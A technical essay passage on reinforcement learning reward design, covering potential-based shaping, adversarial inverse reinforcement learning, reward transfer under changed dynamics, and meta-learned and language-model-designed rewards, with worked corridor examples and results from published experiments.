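| Action | Now leads to | Stored as R(s,a) | Calculated as R(s,a,s′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "left" | B | −0.081 | 0 |
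| A, "right" | A | 0 | −0.081 |
| B, "left" | C | −0.171 | 0 |
| B, "right" | A | 0 | −0.171 |
| C, "left" | G | −0.19 | 0 |
| C, "right" | B | 0 | −0.19 |

With the stored table, "right" still earns 0 in every cell, and "left" is always negative. The best policy therefore always chooses "right", so the agent ends up at A and pushes against the wall forever. This earns 0, while walking from A to the exit would earn about −0.39. Looking ahead does not help, because the agent is correctly maximising the reward it has.

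With R(s,a,s′), the program calculates the reward from the cell the agent actually reaches. A "left" move from C now enters G and earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The moves towards the exit all earn 0 again, the others earn negative rewards, and the agent walks to G. Both versions use the same potential, and in the original corridor they gave identical rewards for every move.

The failure also occurs without shaping when the designer rewards the action that originally led to G instead of rewarding entry into G. In the original corridor, the task reward stored as R(s,a) is 1 for choosing right in C and 0 for everything else. After the swap, the best policy under this reward is to shuttle between C and B, which is worth about 5.3 from C, and never enter G.

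Anyone who has both the stored table and Φ can recover the old layout. For example, moving left from B earns −0.171, so 0.9Φ(s′) − 0.9 = −0.171 and Φ(s′) = 0.81. This is the potential of A, so moving left from B led to A. The stored table therefore passes the recovery test when Φ is known, and it misleads the agent once the dynamics change, as an outdated map would. Without Φ, the same six numbers could be fines that somebody chose.

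The R(s,a,s′) version works because the designer's rule also covers moves that had never happened. An observer of the original corridor would have no evidence about the reward for entering G by moving left. If she infers a reward of the form R(s,a,s′), she can assign any number to that move, by Theorem 4.2.

An observer who chooses R(s,a) has to settle the free numbers in some other way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, then studies how to estimate this reward and use it in a new environment. Suppose the observer of the original corridor takes "always go right" as the reference policy and sets its reward to 0 in every cell. The only reward that fits is then the table that leaves the agent pushing against the wall after the swap. A different reference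 policy would give a reward that fits the original behaviour equally well, but the choice can determine whether the reward works in a new environment.

### Watching the agent in two environments

The economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a forecast based on their past behaviour may fail under a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as a reason to look for the reward behind the behaviour, and they show that observing a second environment can help. If an observer sees agents with the same reward R(s,a) act under two sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant.

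Suppose an observer watches a noisily rational agent head for G in both the original and the swapped corridor. She knows how noisy its choices are and that it receives no reward after the episode ends. By solving the equations for the two corridors together, she finds only one possible R(s,a), which gives every move a reward of −1/9, or about −0.11.

This reward and a prize of 1 at the exit yield the same behaviour because they differ only by potential shaping. With a potential of 10/9 in every cell and 0 in G, an ordinary step earns (0.9 − 1) × 10/9 = −1/9, and entering G earns 1 − 10/9 = −1/9. All six entries in the table are now equal, so nobody could read the layout from them. The stored advantages fitted the original corridor as well as this reward does, but the second corridor rules them out.

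The penalty per move gives the same best policy as the true reward in both corridors, so it is *disentangled* for these two corridors, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines the term.

Two environments are not enough if they are too similar, and demonstrations can be hard to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose which dynamics to watch the expert in. The learner first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those that are most informative about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features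 of states and actions. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

### Which reward the agent has

Theorems of this kind identify the rewards that would produce the same data, but not which of them a particular agent has. In the original corridor, one program might store a prize for entering G, another the six advantages and another a penalty of 1/9 per move. All three agents would make the same choices, but a programmer could open their files and see which reward each one stored. An agent can therefore have one particular reward even when the theorems show that others would produce the same behaviour.

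An inferred reward also need not contain the dynamics. The theorems show that some rewards that fit the behaviour do contain them, and the cost per move shows that others may not. The reward a learning algorithm returns depends on the form of reward it allows, how it sets the free numbers and the environments in which the agent was observed.

Observing an agent under changed dynamics distinguishes the stored advantages from the prize, but it cannot distinguish the prize from its shaped version in the form R(s,a,s′). Skalse and Abate considered every probability distribution over trajectories from a given starting state, including those that no policy could produce. They proved that two rewards agree on all comparisons between such distributions exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. If the discount stays the same, an optimal agent's behaviour cannot reveal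 the potential in any new environment.

This result is a further reason, on the labelling view, to leave the potential out of the agent's goal. The stored table is harder to fit into this view. Its designer may have meant the outdated numbers as advice about reaching G, but the agent maximises them as they stand, and they now keep it at the wall.

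## Experiments that change the dynamics after a reward is learned

The corridor with swapped controls is a thought experiment, but researchers have run similar tests with real learning programs. They infer a reward from an expert's behaviour in one environment, then alter the environment and train a new agent there on the inferred reward. The new agent may find a new way to the expert's goal, or it may keep trying the old route. The expert is usually another program, trained on a reward that the researchers hide from the learner and later use to score the new agent.

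### Separating the goal from the forecast

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine developed the best-known method of this kind in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, trains two programs against each other. An imitator tries to act like the expert, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert:

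D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

π(a|s) is the probability that the imitator takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The imitator's reward is f plus a bonus for acting randomly.

Training ends when the imitator acts just like the expert and the discriminator can't distinguish them. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so exp(f) equals π(a|s), and f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For an expert that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, this logarithm is the advantage. So if f can be any function of state and action, AIRL learns the advantages as its reward. Such a reward failed in the corridor when the controls were swapped.

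Letting the reward depend on the next state would not help by itself, since Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues says that such a reward can be completely unconstrained in a new environment. AIRL instead builds f from two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and Fu and colleagues use it as the reward in the new environment. The rest is a potential-based shaping term with h as its potential. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward r also depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). Fu and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, and a condition on the dynamics, g equals r and h equals V\*, each up to a constant.

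The original corridor shows how this works, leaving the randomness bonus aside. The prize for entering G depends on the next state, so g cannot express it. But a cost of 1/9 per move leads to the same behaviour, and this cost is the same in every cell. If h is 0 in G, only one choice of g and h reproduces all six advantages:

| Cell | g | h | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.111 | −0.301 | 0.81 |
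| B | −0.111 | −0.211 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.111 | −0.111 | 1 |

For a left move from B, for example, f is −0.111 − 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.211 = −0.171. The observer in the previous section had to watch the agent in two corridors to find this penalty per move. Here one corridor is enough because the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

In the three cells, h is V\* minus 10/9, so h contains all the information about the layout, and the researchers discard h. During training, the imitator received both parts as one reward, though one part was a value function. This supports the labelling view. If the researchers kept h and calculated the shaping term from the states the agent actually reaches, the term would act like any outdated potential, which can mislead a new agent early in training but does not change the best policy.

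### When the split works

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues applies when the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state. If the two rewards lead to the same choices in the original environment, and that environment meets a *decomposability condition*, then they have the same best policy under all dynamics, so the learned reward is disentangled. The condition requires that every state be connected to every other by a chain of links, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state.

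The proof uses the fact that two rewards leading to the same choices can differ only by a shaping term. Both rewards depend only on the current state, so this term cannot vary with the next state. Its potential must therefore be equal in all states the agent can reach in one step from a given state. If these equalities link all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ by a constant.

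Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. In the corridor, an extra 0.2 per step would make shuttling between C and B worth 2 and entering G from C worth only 1.2.

A floor of black and white tiles shows why the links matter. Every move takes the agent to a tile of the other colour, so no black tile is linked to a white one. Suppose each step that starts on black earns an extra reward of 1, and each step that starts on white earns an extra −0.9. With a discount of 0.9, every route from a black tile then earns an extra 1 in total, and every route from a white tile an extra 0. This doesn't change the agent's choices, so nobody could detect the extra reward from the expert's behaviour. But if the agent later gains the ability to stand still, waiting on a black tile earns an extra 1 at every step, or 10 in total. An agent whose true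 goal was a white tile with a reward of 1 would wait on a black tile instead.

Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. The proof uses an agent that chooses between action a, which leads to state A, and action b, which leads to state B, and then returns to the start. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same behaviour under these dynamics. But if the two actions' destinations are swapped, the agent still takes action a, which now leads to B.

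This example covers only rewards that depend on the action. A shaped reward calculated from the states the agent reaches depends on s′, but it preserves the best policy under any dynamics, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Theorem 5.2 is therefore too strong as stated.

Later work tried to replace the decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three states. State 2 leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and an agent that enters state 1 or 3 stays there. State 2 links all three states, but the paper argues that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward here. It proposes a different condition:

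rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. In effect, the condition requires the expert to end up in the same region wherever it starts. The example has two separate traps, so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) show in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that large random matrices meet the rank condition with high probability. They conclude that when AIRL rewards transfer poorly, the cause is the training algorithm, not AIRL's design.

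However, the rank condition is flawed because P averages over the expert's actions, while the expert's choices give information only about differences between actions. On the tiled floor, an expert that keeps stepping on and off its goal meets the condition, but the undetectable reward still misleads an agent that can stand still. This remains true as the discount approaches 1, the case the proof addresses.

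The condition can also fail when it should hold. Suppose that state 2 offers three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert chooses each with equal probability. The matrix is the same as before, but the expert's choices now determine a state-only reward up to a constant. The three-state example shows a gap in Theorem 5.1 only if chance, rather than the agent, selects the next state.

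### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when the reward could also depend on the action. After the researchers drew new transition probabilities, an agent trained on the state-only reward acted optimally, while one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random.

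The researchers also tested AIRL on two simulated control tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, going left around a wall while AIRL learned the reward and right around it in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" ran forwards, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test.

They compared AIRL with two other methods. GAN-GCL is an adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single moves. GAIL copies the expert's policy and does not produce a reward that can be reused. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

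| What the researchers transferred | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the disabled ant, it led to 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original had run sideways. The reward led to a gait that the expert never used, so it cannot have been just a record of the expert's movements.

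A state-only reward was not enough by itself, because GAN-GCL failed with one too. But GAN-GCL had also done badly in the original tasks, so its failure in the test is weak evidence about the effect of changed dynamics. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance in the original environment. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 in that environment with an action-dependent reward but only 892 with a state-only one.

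### Depending on a fact without representing it

According to Fu and colleagues, the action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path through the maze, which the wall now blocked. These rewards therefore depended on where the wall had been, but this does not show that they represented the wall. The copied GAIL policy also depended on the wall's old position, and it scored about the same as the action-dependent AIRL reward, −29.9 compared with −31.2.

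The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose someone records which buttons the expert presses and sets a fine of 1 for every "left" and nothing for "right". An agent with this reward walks to G. After the controls are swapped, it ends up pushing against the wall at A, as the agent with the stored advantages does. The person who set the fine need not know where any button leads. Someone who has Φ can recover the old layout from the stored advantages but not from the fines. At most, someone who knows that the expert wanted to leave could guess from the fines that the exit was to the right. The two rewards therefore differ on the recovery test, even though both fail in the same way when the dynamics change.

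A reward inferred in one environment can transfer even worse than a copied policy. Villin and colleagues compared the two on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They also inferred rewards from demonstrations under ten different dynamics, either cycling through the dynamics or letting the learner choose among them. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method under 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible return, multiplied by 100. In "evenly varied" sets, the ten dynamics all differed from one another by similar amounts.

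| Method | Evenly varied sets | Unevenly varied sets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied under one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred under one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward inferred under ten, taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred under ten, chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Using several dynamics helps because, like the second corridor, it rules out rewards that encode facts about one environment. When all the dynamics in a set were equivalent, the methods did about equally well.

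Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals. The learner often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. If walls block every goal but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach. In a solvable maze, a move towards one of these cells might mean that the expert likes the cell or that the cell is on the way to a goal.

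### Other reasons for failure

A new agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. Late in training, the discriminator's data comes from an imitator that acts almost like the expert, so it may no longer score poor behaviour correctly. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found that late GAIL discriminators gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. Every new agent begins with poor runs, so such a reward would mislead it even in the original environment. Fu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including the imitator's moves from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

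*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes learned rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give little guidance elsewhere. This overfitting could also explain a failure in the shifted maze, because the moved wall forces the agent through places the expert had no reason to visit, where the learned reward might be arbitrary.

To separate these explanations, researchers can also train a new agent on the learned reward in the unchanged environment. Luo and colleagues did this with a method that averages many discriminators saved during training, which counters the forgetting. The method also encodes states and actions so that the next state is hard to predict from the code. When they switched off only the encoding, an agent could still learn from the reward in the original HalfCheetah environment, but learned nothing from it under altered gravity.

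This is good evidence that the reward depended on the old dynamics, but weaker evidence that the network had a model of them. In a deterministic simulator, the state and action determine the next state, so any encoding that preserves the state and action also carries information about the next state, whether or not the network uses it to make predictions. The safeguard may have worked by removing details that the network used to recognise the expert's actions.

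In the same study, state-only AIRL rewards did badly under altered gravity. The researchers measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on which of two successive policies was better. The two rewards agreed between 29% and 61% of the time for state-only AIRL, depending on the robot, and at least 91% of the time for the researchers' own method.

The algorithm that trains the imitator may also matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the maze and ant tests with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards that AIRL learned with PPO transferred well, especially when the new agent trained with SAC. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, though they had the same form. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the bonus SAC gives for random actions, while Zhang, Zhou and Zhou attribute it to SAC's use of data from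 earlier policies.

### Inspecting a reward network

Researchers can also examine the reward itself. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly, which should be easier than inferring it from behaviour. In one grid world, a goal block appeared in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received images of the grid before and after each move. Its outputs closely matched the true reward, but they depended mainly on the second image.

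The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. They tested this with images that never occurred in training. When they removed the goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached anything. When they added a second block, the output was close to 0, although the agent had just covered one of the two. With many blocks, the output was strongly negative.

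The shortcut worked because each training grid had a single goal block, which disappeared from view only when the agent covered it. Someone who knows what the network was supposed to reward could infer this from the shortcut. The network does not need to represent it, because it only has to detect whether a block is visible.

Agents sometimes behaved well even when the network's outputs were incorrect. In a version with two goals, the output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, and agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues expect the reward to fail completely in an environment where touching an object removes all the goal blocks, but they did not test this.

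They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mainly on the score display. Hiding the display made the network's outputs much noisier, and the return of agents trained on those outputs fell from 712 to 540. The return of agents trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934. Agents trained on the learned reward therefore achieved 41% of the true-reward agents' return with the display and 58% without it, even though the network had lost its main cue.

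## Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In the transfer tests, the learned reward was flawed because it contained facts about the old environment. Other researchers put such facts into a reward on purpose, because an agent may do better when its reward includes useful hints than when it covers only the task.

### The optimal reward problem

The grid world with food and water comes from a paper that stated the search for good rewards as a formal problem. Singh and colleagues separate the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness*, the measure by which someone outside judges its life. They fix a learning agent, a set of possible rewards and a probability distribution over environments. To score a reward r, they give it to a new agent, let the agent live in a randomly drawn environment, and compute the fitness F(h) of the resulting history h. The optimal reward has the highest average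 fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

The set of possible rewards includes one that equals the agent's fitness gains as they occur, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than this one and may do better.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) describe an experiment in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its four corners. The boxes' locations change from life to life. To eat, the agent must open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000.

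The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. These were the best ones for the harder version:

| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward based on meals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
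| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open for one step after the agent opens it, so the best reward function can give the agent 0.04 more for opening a box than for any other step it takes while hungry. An agent with this reward spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appears, it already knows where the boxes are and how to open them, while an agent rewarded only for eating still has to learn this.

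The difference between 0.5 and 0.3 makes the agent run back and forth between the boxes instead of waiting at one. This works because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking between the boxes usually takes fewer. The best reward therefore depends on how fast boxes close. But nobody could work out the 0.1 probability of a box closing on each step from 0.5 and 0.3, so the reward does badly on the recovery test.

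The bonus for opening boxes also fails the revision test, because it stays the same after 10,000 steps of empty boxes. Its permanence is an advantage in this experiment. Singh and colleagues point out that a potential-based bonus for opening boxes, which acts like a starting estimate, would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues also respond to Sutton and Barto's advice against putting prior knowledge into the reward. They still consider it good advice for designers who rely on guesswork. Their own rewards contain prior knowledge and raise fitness, but finding them took an extensive search.

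### Making up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a reward different from the designer's goal helps because real agents have limited computing power and time. An agent without those limits should not need such a reward.

In the four-cell corridor, if the only reward is the prize at G, an agent that looks one step ahead sees no difference between left and right in A or B, so it wanders. Shaping with Φ = V* solves this problem completely. An agent that looks three steps ahead can already see the prize from A, so the same shaping doesn't help it.

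Sorg and colleagues found this pattern in a small world with three corridors. When a bird eats the worm at the end of one corridor, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers added a weighted bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. At some planning depths, the best weight helped as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no added reward could improve on the reward for eating alone.

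In another version, the bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked. Its model wrongly predicts food in places where it has found food before. In the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and a bird with the best mix of eating reward and bonus ate 408.7. In a longer run, Sorg and colleagues measured 0.075 worms eaten per step with the bonus and 0.115 for a bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked.

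The bonus partly substitutes for a memory, and a bird with a real memory does better still. This favours the labelling view, since the reward is filling in for a missing belief. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels making a similar argument about evolution. A creature that fully understood cause and effect would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but one without this understanding does better if it also cares about eating and sex.

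Some of these rewards depend less on the environment than on the agent. In the Dark Room world, the shortest route to the food leads through a room of two cells that the bird's sensor cannot tell apart. With a reward only for eating, the bird keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side. In the Windy world, a fan blows the bird back in a way that its model cannot represent. Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a penalty for moves that the bird's model had been predicting badly. They then tried the best reward for each world in the other one, with these results in worms per step:

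| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best possible by going the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. Both penalise the bird for relying on a bad model, and the bird's prediction errors show where the model is bad. Neither reward is defined in terms of a room or a fan.

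### A reward network trained through the agent's learning

Trying every candidate is practical only for simple rewards. Zheng and colleagues instead used gradient ascent, which adjusts many parameters at once, to learn a much richer kind of reward.

Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal memory as it reads a sequence. It takes in the agent's whole life so far, including states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes, and outputs a learned reward for the latest step. The agent learns only from these learned rewards. At the start of each life, the researchers draw a new task and give the agent a new random policy but keep the reward network. They train the network to maximise the *lifetime return*, the sum of discounted task rewards over the agent's whole life, which can last thousands of episodes.

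To improve the network, they have to work out how a change in the reward would have changed the agent's learning. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy and η for those of the reward network. The agent learns by a standard rule,

θ′ = θ + α G_η ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where α is the learning rate and G_η is the sum of discounted learned rewards in the episode after action a. A high G_η makes the action more likely in future. Because G_η comes from the network, calculus can show how θ′ would shift if η changed slightly. The gradient for the network is

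∇_η J = E[G_life × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) × ∇_η θ]

The update is a product of three factors. The first, G_life, is the task return from a later action to the end of the life. The second is the effect of the policy on the probability of that action, and the third is the effect of the reward network on the policy. If a later action led to a lot of task reward, the update changes the reward network so that its earlier rewards would have made that action more likely.

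A full calculation would have to trace these effects through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues trace them through five and use a second recurrent network to estimate how much task reward the agent will receive in the rest of its lifetime.

The experiments used four grid worlds. In one of them, Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there in later episodes. Standard novelty bonuses also made the agent explore, but they kept distracting it after it had found the goal. The learned reward avoided this because every training task had exactly one goal.

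In Random ABC, each episode ends when the agent touches one of three objects or runs out of time. The researchers draw each object's value from −1 to 1 for A, from −0.5 to 0 for B and from 0 to 0.5 for C, then keep it fixed for a life of 50 episodes. In one example, the reward network discouraged B throughout and led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and then back to whichever was better. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent maximizing reward in the next episode alone would start with C. Trying A first makes sense in a long life because A might be worth as much as 1.

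Key-Box adds a key, which the agent must pick up before it can open any of three boxes. The task gives no reward for the key, and the positions of the agent, the key and the boxes change in every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. Zheng and colleagues infer from this success that the learned reward captures the need for the key, but they plotted the network's outputs only for the other three worlds.

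In Non-stationary ABC, object A is worth 1 and object C is worth −1, or the reverse, and the values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for going to the better object turned negative. The agent's choices became more random, and after the swap it adapted quickly to the new values. The current episode contains no sign of the coming swap, so the network must have used its memory to keep track of time.

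A network that received only the current step performed much worse than the recurrent network in all four worlds, so an ordinary reward function of the form R(s,a,s′) could not hold the knowledge. Training the network to maximise the return of a single episode also gave worse results in every world except Empty Rooms, because it penalised the network for sending an agent to an unknown object that turned out to be bad.

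### New controls and new learners

Zheng and colleagues then gave the trained reward network to kinds of agents that they had not used to train it. In one test, they reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that left moved the agent right and up moved it down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. In a third, the agents used Q-learning instead of the algorithm used in training. The learned reward helped the new agents learn in all three tests.

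The learned reward was compared with two methods that carry over a policy instead. MAML learns a starting policy that adapts to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy that reads the agent's whole history and adapts through its memory. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward, mostly because its agents could already navigate at the start of their lifetimes, while agents using the learned reward started from random behaviour. With reversed controls, both policy methods did poorly. Neither could run with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

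Reversing the controls is the same test that the table of advantages failed in the corridor. The learned reward passes because it depends on where the agent goes, not on which button it presses. The network received the actions as part of its input, so it could have learned to depend on them.

These tests did not change the facts that the network had learned about the objects. B was still never worth more than 0, and C was still never worth less than 0. If B became the best object, the learned reward would presumably keep steering agents away from it, and they might never discover that it had changed. The experiment shows that the learned reward does not depend on the old controls, but it does not show what happens when other things the network learned stop being true.

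### A reward, or part of a larger learner

The argument that a reward network contains knowledge about the environment is unusually clear here. Each new agent starts with a random policy and random estimates, and inherits only the reward network. If the agent avoids B from the first episodes, the information about B must have come from the network.

One argument for the labelling view comes from Zheng and colleagues, who remark that their method can be seen as an instance of RL² with its parameters split in a particular way. RL² trains one network to turn a history into an action. In their system, the reward network, the learning rule and the policy do this together. The network called "reward" keeps track of which cells the agent has visited, compares A with C and predicts a swap. In most programs, a designer would call such a component a memory or a model. The researchers judge the whole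 system by the task reward, which is separate from this network.

The network stores knowledge in its memory and its weights, and the revision test gives different results for the two. The memory changes during a life, so the network's outputs change as soon as the agent finds the goal in Empty Rooms. The weights stay fixed after training and encode the assumption that there is only one goal, so an agent in a house with two goals would probably settle for the first one it found.

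RL² keeps similar knowledge in a policy and does better with the original controls, so the knowledge does not have to be in a reward. But the policy version fails when the controls change, so moving the knowledge also changes which new situations the agent can handle. The containment view is right that the learned reward network holds facts, but this is weak evidence about ordinary reward functions, which have no memory.

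Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a theory of rewards that depend on history. They treat an agent's situation as a pair, the physical state s and the history h of everything it has observed. The best achievable value of this pair splits into two parts:

V*(s,h) = [V*(s,h) − V*(s,h₀)] + V*(s,h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of the information gathered so far, and the other is the value of being in s given only the initial beliefs. On this account, added rewards help by correcting an agent's wrong estimates of one part or the other. A bonus for novelty makes up for neglect of information, and a bonus for being near the goal makes up for a poor initial belief about where reward is likely.

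Lidayan and colleagues also extend the shaping theorem to histories. A bonus of γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history one step after h, never changes which learning algorithm is best, whatever φ is. In one experiment, an agent learns to play a game with two levers, one of which pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent has ten pulls and does not know which lever is which. If its first pull pays out, there is a 0.9 chance that it has found the good lever. Lidayan and colleagues used this as a hint by counting the pulls of whichever lever paid out first. When they used the count as a potential, training went faster and the agent still reached the best strategy. When they used the count directly as a reward, the agent learned to stay with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the bad one, and never reached the best strategy.

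The same hint worked as advice when given as a potential but became part of the agent's goal when given as a plain reward. The network of Zheng and colleagues does not have to take the potential form, so this theorem does not guarantee that its rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Searches led by language models

Recent work applies the idea to other learners and larger tasks. Zheng and colleagues use a gradient that requires the agent to adjust its policy by gradient steps. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) replaces the real learner in the calculation with a simplified one that plans a few steps ahead, so its update rule works for any reinforcement learning agent.

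*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to trial and selection to find rewards that produce policies that work in environments not seen in training. Training every agent from scratch would take a lot of compute, so the method starts each generation from a policy trained in the previous one. This weakens the case that the reward contains the knowledge, because each new learner inherits a policy as well as a reward.

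Language models can also write the candidate rewards. *R^2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards that a language model has produced. It uses task performance only to choose among rewards, never to train the agent. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to propose better rewards. The model writes a formula that combines a few ready-made signals, such as whether the task succeeded and how good the steps were in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. A second language model trains on this reward, and its success rate on held-back tasks becomes the reward for the first.

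Cheng and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the second model with the best formula as its reward. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, it completed 65.0% of tasks from two types it had not trained on, compared with 29.7% for a model rewarded only for success and 30.5% for one rewarded with the plain average of all the signals. The average had helped substantially on familiar types of task, so the gain on new ones came from how the formula combined the signals.

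Such a formula is easy to read. It records which signs of progress are worth rewarding, but not where things are in the house. In a test on school mathematics, Cheng and colleagues reversed one signal so that it penalised correct formatting, and the proposing model learned to give it a negative weight. General knowledge of which formulas work accumulates in the proposing model's parameters rather than in the reward.

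Some rewards are called "meta-learned" even though they were fitted without measuring the progress of any agent trained on them. For example, *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) fits a bonus for language models to pairs of better and worse answers from 64 kinds of task, then freezes it. With the bonus, a model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%.

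Chu argues that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because it is close to potential-based. But in tasks that end, a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to do this only if the potential of the final state, here the finished answer, is 0. A bonus that met this condition could not rank one finished answer above another. The higher score may therefore come from a changed objective as well as from faster learning.

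## Reading the environment out of a value function

Singh and colleagues had to search through thousands of rewards for one that captured useful facts about the environment. A value function captures such facts automatically, but each value combines facts about the layout with facts about the reward. The value function passes the recovery test only if someone can separate the two.

### Counting visits

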